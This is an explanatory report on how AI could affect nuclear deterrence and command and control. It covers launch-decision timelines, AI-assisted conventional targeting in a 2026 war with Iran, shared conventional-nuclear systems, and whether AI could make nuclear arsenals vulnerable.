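# AI-Enabled Deterrence, Nuclear Deterrence and Secrecy in Nuclear Command and Control

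## What are nuclear deterrence and nuclear command and control, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The threat works only if some weapons would survive the attack and leaders could still order crews to fire them. Nuclear command and control determines who may give that order and includes the sensors, command posts, radios and procedures that connect that person to the weapons. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces some of the first links between warning systems and military operators to the late 1950s, when the SAGE air-defense system ran on one of the first computer networks. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of steps in command and control that software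 can perform or influence, from recognizing a missile launch to comparing options for a president.

### How nuclear threats work

A state can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening to destroy things the opponent values if it attacks. Denial means convincing the opponent that the attack would fail, for instance because defenses would stop it or the targets are too well hidden. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. Compellence differs from deterrence in that it uses threats to make an opponent do something, or undo something it has already done.

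*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) takes its conditions for a successful deterrent threat from the economist Thomas Schelling. The opponent must receive and understand the threat, and the threatened harm must fall on something the opponent values. The opponent must also believe that the threat would be carried out, which strategists call credibility. Finally, it must believe that holding back will spare it, since a government that expects to be struck anyway gains nothing by restraint. These conditions all depend on the opponent's perception, so a sincere threat backed by capable forces can still fail.

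A threat of punishment is empty if the attacker can first destroy the weapons behind it. States therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons among missiles in silos, submarines and bombers, and the submarines at sea are the hardest to find. Two planning formulas in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, make plain how much depends on survival:

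probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defenses

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy strike. It is multiplied by the probabilities of reliability, penetration and damage to give damage expectancy. If each of those three has an illustrative value of 0.9, a submarine missile with a 0.95 chance of surviving has a damage expectancy of about 0.69, and a silo missile with a 0.1 chance has about 0.07. An enemy that learns to find submarines lowers the submarine missile's damage expectancy toward the silo missile's without building more warheads.

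Strategic stability is the condition in which neither of two rivals sees an advantage in striking first, because each could retaliate after any attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged that only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate disarming the United States. They thought even Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy a large part of the US force unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines.

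Mutual vulnerability also makes nuclear threats hard to believe. Suppose an enemy has destroyed a few American bases and still holds hundreds of warheads in reserve. Retaliation would not bring back the bases, and it would invite strikes on American cities. A president might well decide against it, and an enemy who foresees that decision has less to fear. Threats to retaliate on behalf of an ally are even harder to believe, because the United States must seem willing to risk its own cities for another country's. Chambers and colleagues write that before a large first strike, Russia would probably want to be confident that it could persuade US leaders to back down. In their view, the US ability to launch within minutes undermines that confidence by making the American response harder to predict. Schelling's answer to this problem of credibility was brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of a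 shared risk that neither side fully controls.

### Authority and the means to exercise it

US doctrine separates the authority to use nuclear weapons from the means of exercising it. The Department of Defense defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications that make this possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

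Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions of NC2 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the drafting and revision of plans for using the weapons.
- Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and distribution of information about forces, possible targets and events around the world.
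- Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order.
- Force direction is the carrying out of decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons.

Official usage is looser. The Department of Defense lists the same five as functions that NC3 performs. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gives a different list of five, beginning with detection and warning. Both lists cover much the same activities.

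Two demands shape the system. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to fire or detonate them by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement and note that its two halves conflict. A lock that keeps out an impostor can also delay a legitimate order. Hays gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons that were designed to slow the process down.

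### One launch decision, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the timeline, starting at launch, of what would follow if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Blair was a missile launch officer before turning to research.

Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles. They send the data to warning teams at several sites, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. By minute 4, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President between minutes 4 and 9 and connect whichever senior advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has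 about a minute to describe the threat, the response options and their consequences.

Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, and Chambers and colleagues describe this as a condition for treating a signal as a viable threat. On Blair's timeline, however, the President hears the options before radar confirms the attack. Hays likewise thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President.

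Deliberation ends at about minute 17. A military aide carries the "football", a satchel with prepared war plans, and the President can choose one of them or, if time allows, ask for another. The President then takes half a minute or less to prove his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon command center needs about two more minutes to write and send an emergency action message. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that prove the message is genuine.

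Between minutes 20 and 22, the crews check the message against codes they hold, and the missile crews target and unlock their missiles and send the launch signals. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to explode on US soil between minutes 27 and 30. US submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers need eight hours or more.

Analysts disagree about how much of this half hour the President would have to decide. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes. A year earlier, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gave six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two to three at most. The estimates probably differ because analysts set aside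 different amounts of time for confirming the attack and firing the missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, allows two minutes for firing land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Missiles from Russian submarines near the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, which on Blair's timeline is before the President would have made a decision.

Analysts also disagree about how much time pressure affects a president's decision whether to launch. Blair saw the procedure as a prepared script that pressed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Chambers and colleagues argue instead that a president can go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and that launch is never the default. Losing a few silos would also give a president little reason to hurry while submarines survived. Launch on warning means firing after sensors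 report an attack but before warheads land. The United States keeps that option, but its policy is not to rely on it. Blair's half hour is therefore the hardest case, and in other crises a president might have days or weeks.

### Four kinds of software

The word "AI" covers programs that work, and fail, in quite different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) puts existing missile-warning systems in this group. These systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and human operators then check the result. Expert systems, which apply inference rules to a store of specialist knowledge, are similar.

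A machine-learning classifier learns from examples to distinguish, for instance, a rocket plume from a fire or a missile launcher from a truck. People don't write the rule it uses, and often can't state it afterwards. The method needs representative examples, which are hard to get for an event that has never happened, such as a large nuclear attack. Machine learning also helps to combine data and predict when equipment will break down. Mishra and Reiner cite NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

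A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. It can summarize reports, answer questions and propose courses of action, but it can also write fluent text that is wrong. US federal agencies were already testing such tools in September 2025, when Shanahan judged the models of that time too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions.

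An AI agent acts on its own to pursue a goal, taking a series of steps across programs and networks without a person prompting each one. Today's agents are usually built around a language model. Shanahan expects armed forces to adopt agents but sees enormous risk in using them for nuclear operations, partly because it is harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task.

The possible uses that Shanahan, Mishra and Reiner and Hays discuss fall at different points on Blair's timeline:

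| Step | Minutes after launch | Established technology | Possible role for newer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and planning | Before launch | Databases, target models, maintenance forecasts | Classifiers search imagery; language models draft assessments |
| Detection and attack assessment | 1–15 | Rule-based launch detection | Classifiers combine sensor data and separate missiles from decoys |
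| Conference, briefing and deliberation | 4–17 | Automated displays, voice conferences | Language models summarize; agents generate and compare options |
| Order and transmission | 17–20 | Identity codes, encryption | Machine learning flags suspicious messages |
| Crew action | 20–27 | Authentication codes, electronic locks | Machine learning monitors weapon status; agents could fire only if a state delegated launch |

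How much AI is already in nuclear command depends on how AI is defined. Mishra and Reiner, who count rule-based programs as AI, write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. In the same month, Shanahan wrote that he had found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. The two statements are compatible if Shanahan means only newer kinds of AI, though a tool like Pathfinder is a borderline case.

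AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the NC3 system. For example, a classifier in an ordinary intelligence unit might report that Russian mobile launchers have left their bases. A language model condenses that report into a daily summary, and an officer who has read it joins the emergency conference at minute 8. AI has then shaped what the President hears, even though no NC3 system contains any AI. Shanahan worries more about this indirect influence than about automated launch, because governments can prohibit automated launch fairly easily, but leaders may not even know that the indirect influence exists.

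### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a system cannot act until a person authorizes the action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the definition the Pentagon adopted for weapons in 2012, which requires an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human is on the loop if the system chooses and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts without any such check.

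These terms fit a single weapon better than a chain of decisions. The US launch sequence involves people at many points: the analysts who judge the warning, the President, the officers who send the order, and the crews, who work under a rule that two people must act together. The phrase "a human in the loop" could refer to any of them. If software filtered out signals before any analyst saw them, a person would still authorize the launch, even though no one had approved the filtering. Most nuclear-armed governments have endorsed human control in some form, but they have not agreed on what it requires of AI.

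A human in the loop may also fail to exercise independent judgment. People tend to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, which is called automation bias, and Shanahan expects this to be strongest under the time pressure and ambiguity of a crisis. A president with six minutes to decide has little chance to question how a program reached its assessment.

### Two meanings of AI-enabled deterrence

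AI-enabled deterrence can mean using AI in non-nuclear forces to find targets, guide drones, run cyber operations or advise commanders, which makes a conventional threat of punishment or denial more convincing. It can also mean using AI in nuclear forces to support warning, planning or launch. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that changes whatever it is used in, and concludes that AI will have no uniform effect on deterrence. She treats attempts to deter a rival from building or using AI as a separate matter.

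The effect of AI in non-nuclear forces on nuclear deterrence depends largely on how it affects the other side's second-strike capability. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably locate mobile launchers and submarines, the country that owns them might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first. This danger would exist even if AI were never used in nuclear command and control.

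Inside nuclear forces, the concerns are whether a warning is accurate, whether the President understands the basis for it, and whether anyone can still call off a response. Lonergan points out that autonomy may make a threat more credible if the opponent knows about it, but weakens the assurance that restraint will bring safety if nobody can recall the machine.

Conventional and nuclear operations share equipment, which is called entanglement. Some US missile-warning radars also serve missile defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hays notes that the AEHF satellites were built to carry nuclear orders through a nuclear war but mostly carry conventional military traffic. An AI tool that a conventional command installs on a shared system may therefore also affect nuclear operations.

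## How do AI-assisted decisions about conventional force affect nuclear deterrence?

When two nuclear-armed states fight with conventional weapons, nuclear deterrence limits what each dares to do. A commander who spares the enemy's missile bases, or a government that halts an advance short of the enemy's capital, is responding to a nuclear threat even if nobody has stated it. Neither side knows exactly what would lead the other to use nuclear weapons, and governments often keep that threshold vague so that an opponent can't operate safely just below it.

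A planner who took this into account would order a strike only if

military value of the strike > added probability of nuclear use × harm from nuclear use

For most targets, the added probability is close to zero and planners can ignore the right-hand side. For a few, such as a radar that detects incoming missiles, the added probability may outweigh everything else. A program that ranks targets by military value calculates only the left-hand side. Someone must record which targets matter to the enemy's nuclear forces before the program can include the right-hand side, and the enemy keeps much of that information secret.

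The limit has also become easier to cross with conventional weapons alone. Nuclear-armed states have begun to include the threat from advanced conventional weapons in their nuclear doctrines, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

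Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, showed how armed forces now use AI to choose conventional targets and how errors go uncaught. It could not show how a nuclear-armed opponent would react, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

The main program was the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. As Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and a direction of attack. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders could then list targets by type, such as radar stations, communications nodes or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic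 importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others in its place.

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel. The White House figures that Klare cites include more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defense targets, together about 27 percent of all targets struck. In a war with a nuclear-armed state, those two categories would be among the most likely to contain equipment that nuclear forces also use.

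It is uncertain how much officers relied on the Maven software, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes its exact use as unclear. Admiral Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Votel, a retired general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that he favors AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told the same site that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Amaral, a Chatham House researcher quoted by Klare, doubts that this distinction will hold in practice, because human approval could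 become "a mere formality".

The dispute is about a cruise missile that hit a girls' elementary school in Minab on the first day and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources told Semafor much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

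Later reports describe a longer series of failures. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. Three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to recheck outdated target intelligence, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says senior officials ignored them. An official quoted by the television station KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

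Commentators at Lawfare, a national security law site, argued that AI in the targeting process was not the real problem, and pointed to the mistaken US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians in August 2021. The evidence so far supports them on Minab, where an obsolete record reached the strike list and stayed there through human review. An obsolete or incomplete record about a radar could also get through review, with or without AI, and a faster process gives reviewers less time to notice the error.

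### Shared sensors and networks

Conventional and nuclear forces sometimes rely on the same equipment, an overlap known as entanglement. Armed forces share equipment because it is cheaper and because the same radar or satellite can often do both jobs. An attack on a shared system may leave the owner less able to detect a nuclear attack or send a nuclear order, whatever the attacker intended. The owner also has to guess what the attacker intended, since a state preparing a nuclear first strike would probably want to destroy the same radars and communications links. Cyber operations have both effects too. Malicious code planted in a conventional network for spying may look, to the people who find it, like preparation to block nuclear orders.

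Outsiders have trouble finding out which systems conventional and nuclear forces share. Su and colleagues describe the structure of nuclear command systems as opaque and very different from state to state. The term also varies in meaning. In China it refers mainly to software and applications for command-and-control systems, while the US definition covers much more infrastructure. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions omit the many other networks and sensors that feed into them. He adds that some other nuclear-armed states separate conventional and nuclear systems even less clearly.

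A machine-learning classifier would have difficulty identifying which command posts receive a radar's data. It can learn to recognize a radar antenna in an image because many labeled pictures of antennas exist, but the image doesn't show where the data goes. Intercepted communications might, though analysts would need to know what to look for, and the software would need a category for it.

Entanglement also affects how rivals interpret each other's modernization. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilizing. A state may create that perception unintentionally by installing an AI tool for conventional purposes on a shared network.

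### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

Entanglement can lead a state to hit nuclear-related targets by accident, but a state may also attack them deliberately. A conventional warhead that destroys a missile in its silo weakens retaliation as much as a nuclear one would. Conventional missiles that cut every link to a silo field would have much the same effect while the links were down.

AI makes conventional attacks on nuclear forces more practical by finding targets, perhaps including mobile launchers and submarines, and guiding weapons to them. Su and colleagues add that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could let even technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, disrupt a stronger opponent's forces. A nuclear-armed state may therefore have to worry about more potential attackers than when only another major nuclear power could threaten its arsenal.

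A state that fears an attack on its nuclear weapons can build more kinds of them so that no single method of attack destroys them all. It can also adopt launch on warning, which protects the weapons but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Su and colleagues also describe a fear of false negatives, in which warning systems miss a fast, precise and stealthy strike, conventional or nuclear. They think this fear may lead states to adopt AI in warning systems sooner and more widely.

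### Less time for political decisions

Much of the military case for AI rests on speed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains the advantage through the OODA loop, in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A force that completes the loop faster can act again before its enemy has adjusted to the last move. Cooper credited AI with cutting processes in Iran from hours or days to seconds. According to the Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat intelligence reached aircraft cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

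Political decisions don't speed up in the same way. A cabinet still has to meet and consult allies, and the enemy's leaders still have to consider their reply to any message. On the first day of strikes in Iran, US forces hit a new target about every 86 seconds on average. At that rate, if a government needed 12 hours to send a warning and weigh the answer, its forces would hit about 500 more targets in the meantime. The enemy's leaders might then reject an offer they would have accepted when it was sent, or conclude that it was a trick.

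Leaders in a conventional war may have days to decide whether to widen it, but fast operations could shorten that time. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control as the time to intervene shrinks.

Speed does not have to have this effect, because a commander can pause, and software that processes data in seconds could leave leaders more time to think. Su and colleagues mention this possibility for attack warning. The outcome depends on whether armed forces use the time they save to deliberate or to strike more targets. US officers described the fast pace in Iran as an advantage because it kept Iranian forces from recovering, which suggests that commanders will be reluctant to pause.

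### Intelligence that carries no label

Shanahan fears that AI's indirect influence on nuclear decisions will cause what he calls cascading effects, in which mistakes spread from one system to another. An error may start in a flawed model or in data that an enemy has corrupted. A second program uses the first one's output without checking it, a third combines it with other reports, and by the time an officer reads the result, the original error is hard to see. He also expects emergent behavior, outcomes that nobody programmed and that arise only when several systems interact. Automation bias would make people less likely to question the results of either.

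Enemies could exploit the same paths. For example, Shanahan writes, they could fake audio or video of a leader's statement, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs analysts use to judge whether an attack is coming. Targeting the intelligence that leaders rely on may be easier than breaking into a guarded nuclear network.

Missing labels can also lead an adviser to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear launch at 10 percent. A report then arrives that is four times as likely to appear if preparations are under way as if they are not, which raises the estimate to about 31 percent. A second, equally strong and independent report would raise it to 64 percent. But if both reports come from the same classifier's reading of the same image, the second adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 31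 percent. The adviser cannot tell these cases apart unless each report identifies the software that produced it.

Shanahan proposes that US leaders require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support the drafting of nuclear options. He also wants studies that map the ways AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous. He thinks exercises and wargames would help but would not be enough, because no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

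The evidence that such influence would go unnoticed comes from conventional strikes. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, and *The Independent* asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. A disclosure rule would need records that the military either did not keep or could not retrieve.

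The proposal also has gaps. It covers only generative AI, so a classifier's reading of an image could still arrive without a label, although Shanahan says elsewhere that leaders must understand whatever role AI played. People would have to keep the label each time they summarized or merged a report. And once analysts use language models for almost everything, readers will learn very little from "AI was used." A more useful label would describe what the software did, which sources it used, and whether a person had checked them.

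Shanahan gives no example of a cascade that reached a nuclear decision, and concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those of the pre-AI era. He argues for precaution because of the scale of the possible harm. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes a cascade involving conventional force, in which a partly invented intelligence assessment leads to a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

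### One radar, seen from both sides

These mechanisms can combine, as in a hypothetical conventional war over an island between two nuclear-armed countries, A and B. A coastal radar in B directs fighter aircraft and also sends data to B's missile-warning center, but A's target database does not record this second use.

| Event | What A sees | What B sees | Who could catch the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
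| A's targeting tool ranks the radar third among 200 air-defense targets | A valuable target that protects B's fighters | Nothing yet | The analyst who maintains the database, by recording the radar's second role |
| An officer in A approves the strike | An air-defense radar, a suitable missile and little risk to civilians | Nothing yet | The officer, but only with information from outside the tool |
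| A missile destroys the radar | A gap through which aircraft can fly | Lost warning coverage in one direction, perhaps before a nuclear attack | B's warning officers, by checking other sensors; A's leaders, by explaining the strike |
| B moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | A classifier's alert, which a language model summarizes as possible launch preparations | A precaution to protect its ability to retaliate | An analyst in A who connects the move with the strike |
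| A's leaders raise the alert level of their nuclear forces | A response to an unprovoked threat | Confirmation that the strike on the radar was the first step | An adviser who asks what the assessment rests on and what A did beforehand |

Neither side acted recklessly. A kept a human in the loop, and the officer judged the target correctly on the information available. The approval was a weak safeguard because the officer and the tool relied on the same incomplete record. A second officer reading the same screen would have added little. An analyst with a different source, or a rule that sent every long-range radar to senior officials for review, would have been more likely to catch the error.

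Modern target lists are so long that even rare mistakes become likely. Suppose A plans to strike 2,000 command-and-control targets, about as many as the United States struck in Iran, and 0.5 percent of them, or ten, also serve B's nuclear forces. If reviewers catch each of the ten with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With a catch rate of 99 percent, it is still nearly 10 percent. If the reviewers all use the same faulty database, their mistakes won't be independent, and they may miss several targets for the same reason.

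Stricter rules have drawbacks. Senior officials can review only so many targets a day, and leaving shared radars intact would put A's pilots at risk. B would also learn that giving its air defenses a nuclear role protects them, and might deliberately entangle its nuclear and conventional forces.

### Joining conventional and nuclear planning

US lawmakers have considered having a single office connect conventional and nuclear forces. Conventional-nuclear integration means planning, equipping and training these forces to operate together, including after an enemy has used nuclear weapons. Entanglement can arise without any such plan.

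The House version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would designate Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, as a National Center for Conventional-Nuclear Integration. Under section 1632, the center would oversee the integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities within the Air Force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* of the bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved the whole bill 44 to 12. The Administration opposes the section but supports its goal, according to a statement quoted by the Association of Air Force Missileers.

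Such a center could reduce the danger in the radar example. Officers who know how nuclear forces depend on shared systems could mark sensitive targets in the databases that conventional planners use and review AI tools before anyone installs them on a shared network. But the summary does not list AI among the center's duties, and a center inside the Air Force would have no obvious authority over the Army's or Navy's targeting software.

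Integrating conventional and nuclear forces could also entangle them further. Air Force staff writing in Air University's *Conventional and Nuclear Munitions Integration, Acquisition, and Agile Fielding* object to a US policy that restricts loading conventional and nuclear weapons on the same aircraft. They call it an old Cold War practice that must give way if bombers and fighters are to be more flexible. But the restriction may reassure an opponent, because it makes a bomber on a conventional raid unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons. Without it, an opponent tracking the aircraft would have one more reason to assume a nuclear attack was coming.

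### The case that AI reduces reliance on nuclear threats

Better conventional forces could also make nuclear weapons less central to deterrence. A threat to destroy attacking ships and aircraft with precise conventional weapons is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation for a few lost bases. If AI helps a defender find those ships and aircraft quickly, it strengthens deterrence by denial and makes the defender's leaders less likely to have to choose between accepting defeat and using nuclear weapons.

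Better information may also help. Chatham House lists greater situational awareness and more informed decisions among the possible benefits of military AI. Despite his warnings, Shanahan accepts that AI could be stabilizing in some contexts, for example by improving early warning or the monitoring of arms control agreements. In the radar example, a tool that combined more sources might have found the link to the missile-warning center and warned the officer. The Minab investigation also supports this view, since software that connected the separate systems might have brought the analyst's note to someone's attention.

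These benefits depend on AI making strikes more accurate, and the record is mixed. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an Airwars investigation of early AI targeting in Somalia, Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm and reports that civilian harm rose after its introduction. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, and the software has changed a great deal since, but the finding does not support the claim that AI targeting is inherently precise. Members of Congress have proposed safeguards for AI targeting, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that the United States has to stay ahead and named "targeting cycles" among AI's advantages, as Lee reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

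Even accurate conventional weapons may reduce only one side's reliance on nuclear threats. A state that can defeat an invasion with conventional missiles has less need to threaten nuclear use, but if those missiles could also destroy its opponent's radars, command posts and launchers, the opponent may come to depend more on nuclear weapons. The benefit is greatest when the weapons can stop an attack but pose little danger to nuclear forces, as with short-range missiles that sink landing ships. Long-range missiles and software that can search a whole country for targets do not give an opponent that reassurance, and the opponent cannot easily check which targets the software is set to exclude.

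## Could AI make nuclear arsenals vulnerable, or take over their deterrent role?

Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces or their command systems counterforce. They call such an attack a splendid first strike if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate. As far as public sources show, no state could carry one out against a major nuclear power today. The dispute is about whether that will change in the next ten or twenty years, and what governments will do if they think a rival is close to being able to carry one out.

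Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make a rival's nuclear arsenal vulnerable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, expects AI to make the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors cheap enough to build in huge numbers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they expect deterrence to survive. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is also sceptical that AI will undermine deterrence, though he thinks much depends on how secure governments believe their weapons to be.

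Lalwani describes three ways to take away a second-strike capability: destroying all the weapons, cutting the links that carry the order to fire them, and intercepting whatever the victim launches. An attacker would probably combine them, using missile defense against the few weapons that survived and a cyberattack to delay the order.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is p¹⁰. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the number of launchers grows.

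| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 2 | All of 10 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

If the chance of destroying each launcher, p, is 90 percent, an attack on ten launchers leaves at least one survivor about two times in three. Even at 99 percent, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. p is the product of the chances that the attacker finds the launcher, gets its position to a weapon, strikes before it moves and then destroys it. If each step works 97 percent of the time, p is only about 89 percent, and the chance of destroying all ten launchers is about 30 percent.

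The attempts would not really be independent, since the same software would probably search for every launcher. Correlated errors make complete success more likely but failure far worse. If the software found all ten launchers nine times out of ten, and missed them all the other time because the defender had started using a new kind of netting, each launcher would still have a 90 percent chance of being destroyed. The attacker would destroy all ten 90 percent of the time instead of 35 percent, but all ten would survive the other 10 percent of the time. With independent errors, the chance of all ten surviving would be one in ten billion.

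An attacker could not find out beforehand which case applied, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons are, let alone risk the country by acting on it.

The number of hidden weapons also depends on when the attack comes. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons then, and most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. The attacker would have to find a handful of submarines and destroy everything else at known locations before leaders could respond. This moves the problem toward the left-hand column of the table. It also means a defender can undo much of the attacker's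 work by sending launchers and submarines out on patrol.

A few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Nuclear specialists, he says, have long disagreed about how much the number of surviving weapons matters. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate it. US policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that being able to limit the loss makes American threats more credible. In a calm period, the prospect of losing even two cities should deter almost any leader. Damage limitation matters more in a crisis, when a leader who already expects a nuclear attack might strike first to reduce the damage.

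### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and layers of water and the shape of the seabed distort it. Designers make propellers, hulls and machinery so quiet that shipping and other background noise can drown them out. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because neither crew detects the other.

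AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor might detect a slight disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the sea surface in some conditions. Pimpale would add satellites that send pulses of laser light into the water. He says these could detect even stationary submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only from time to time.

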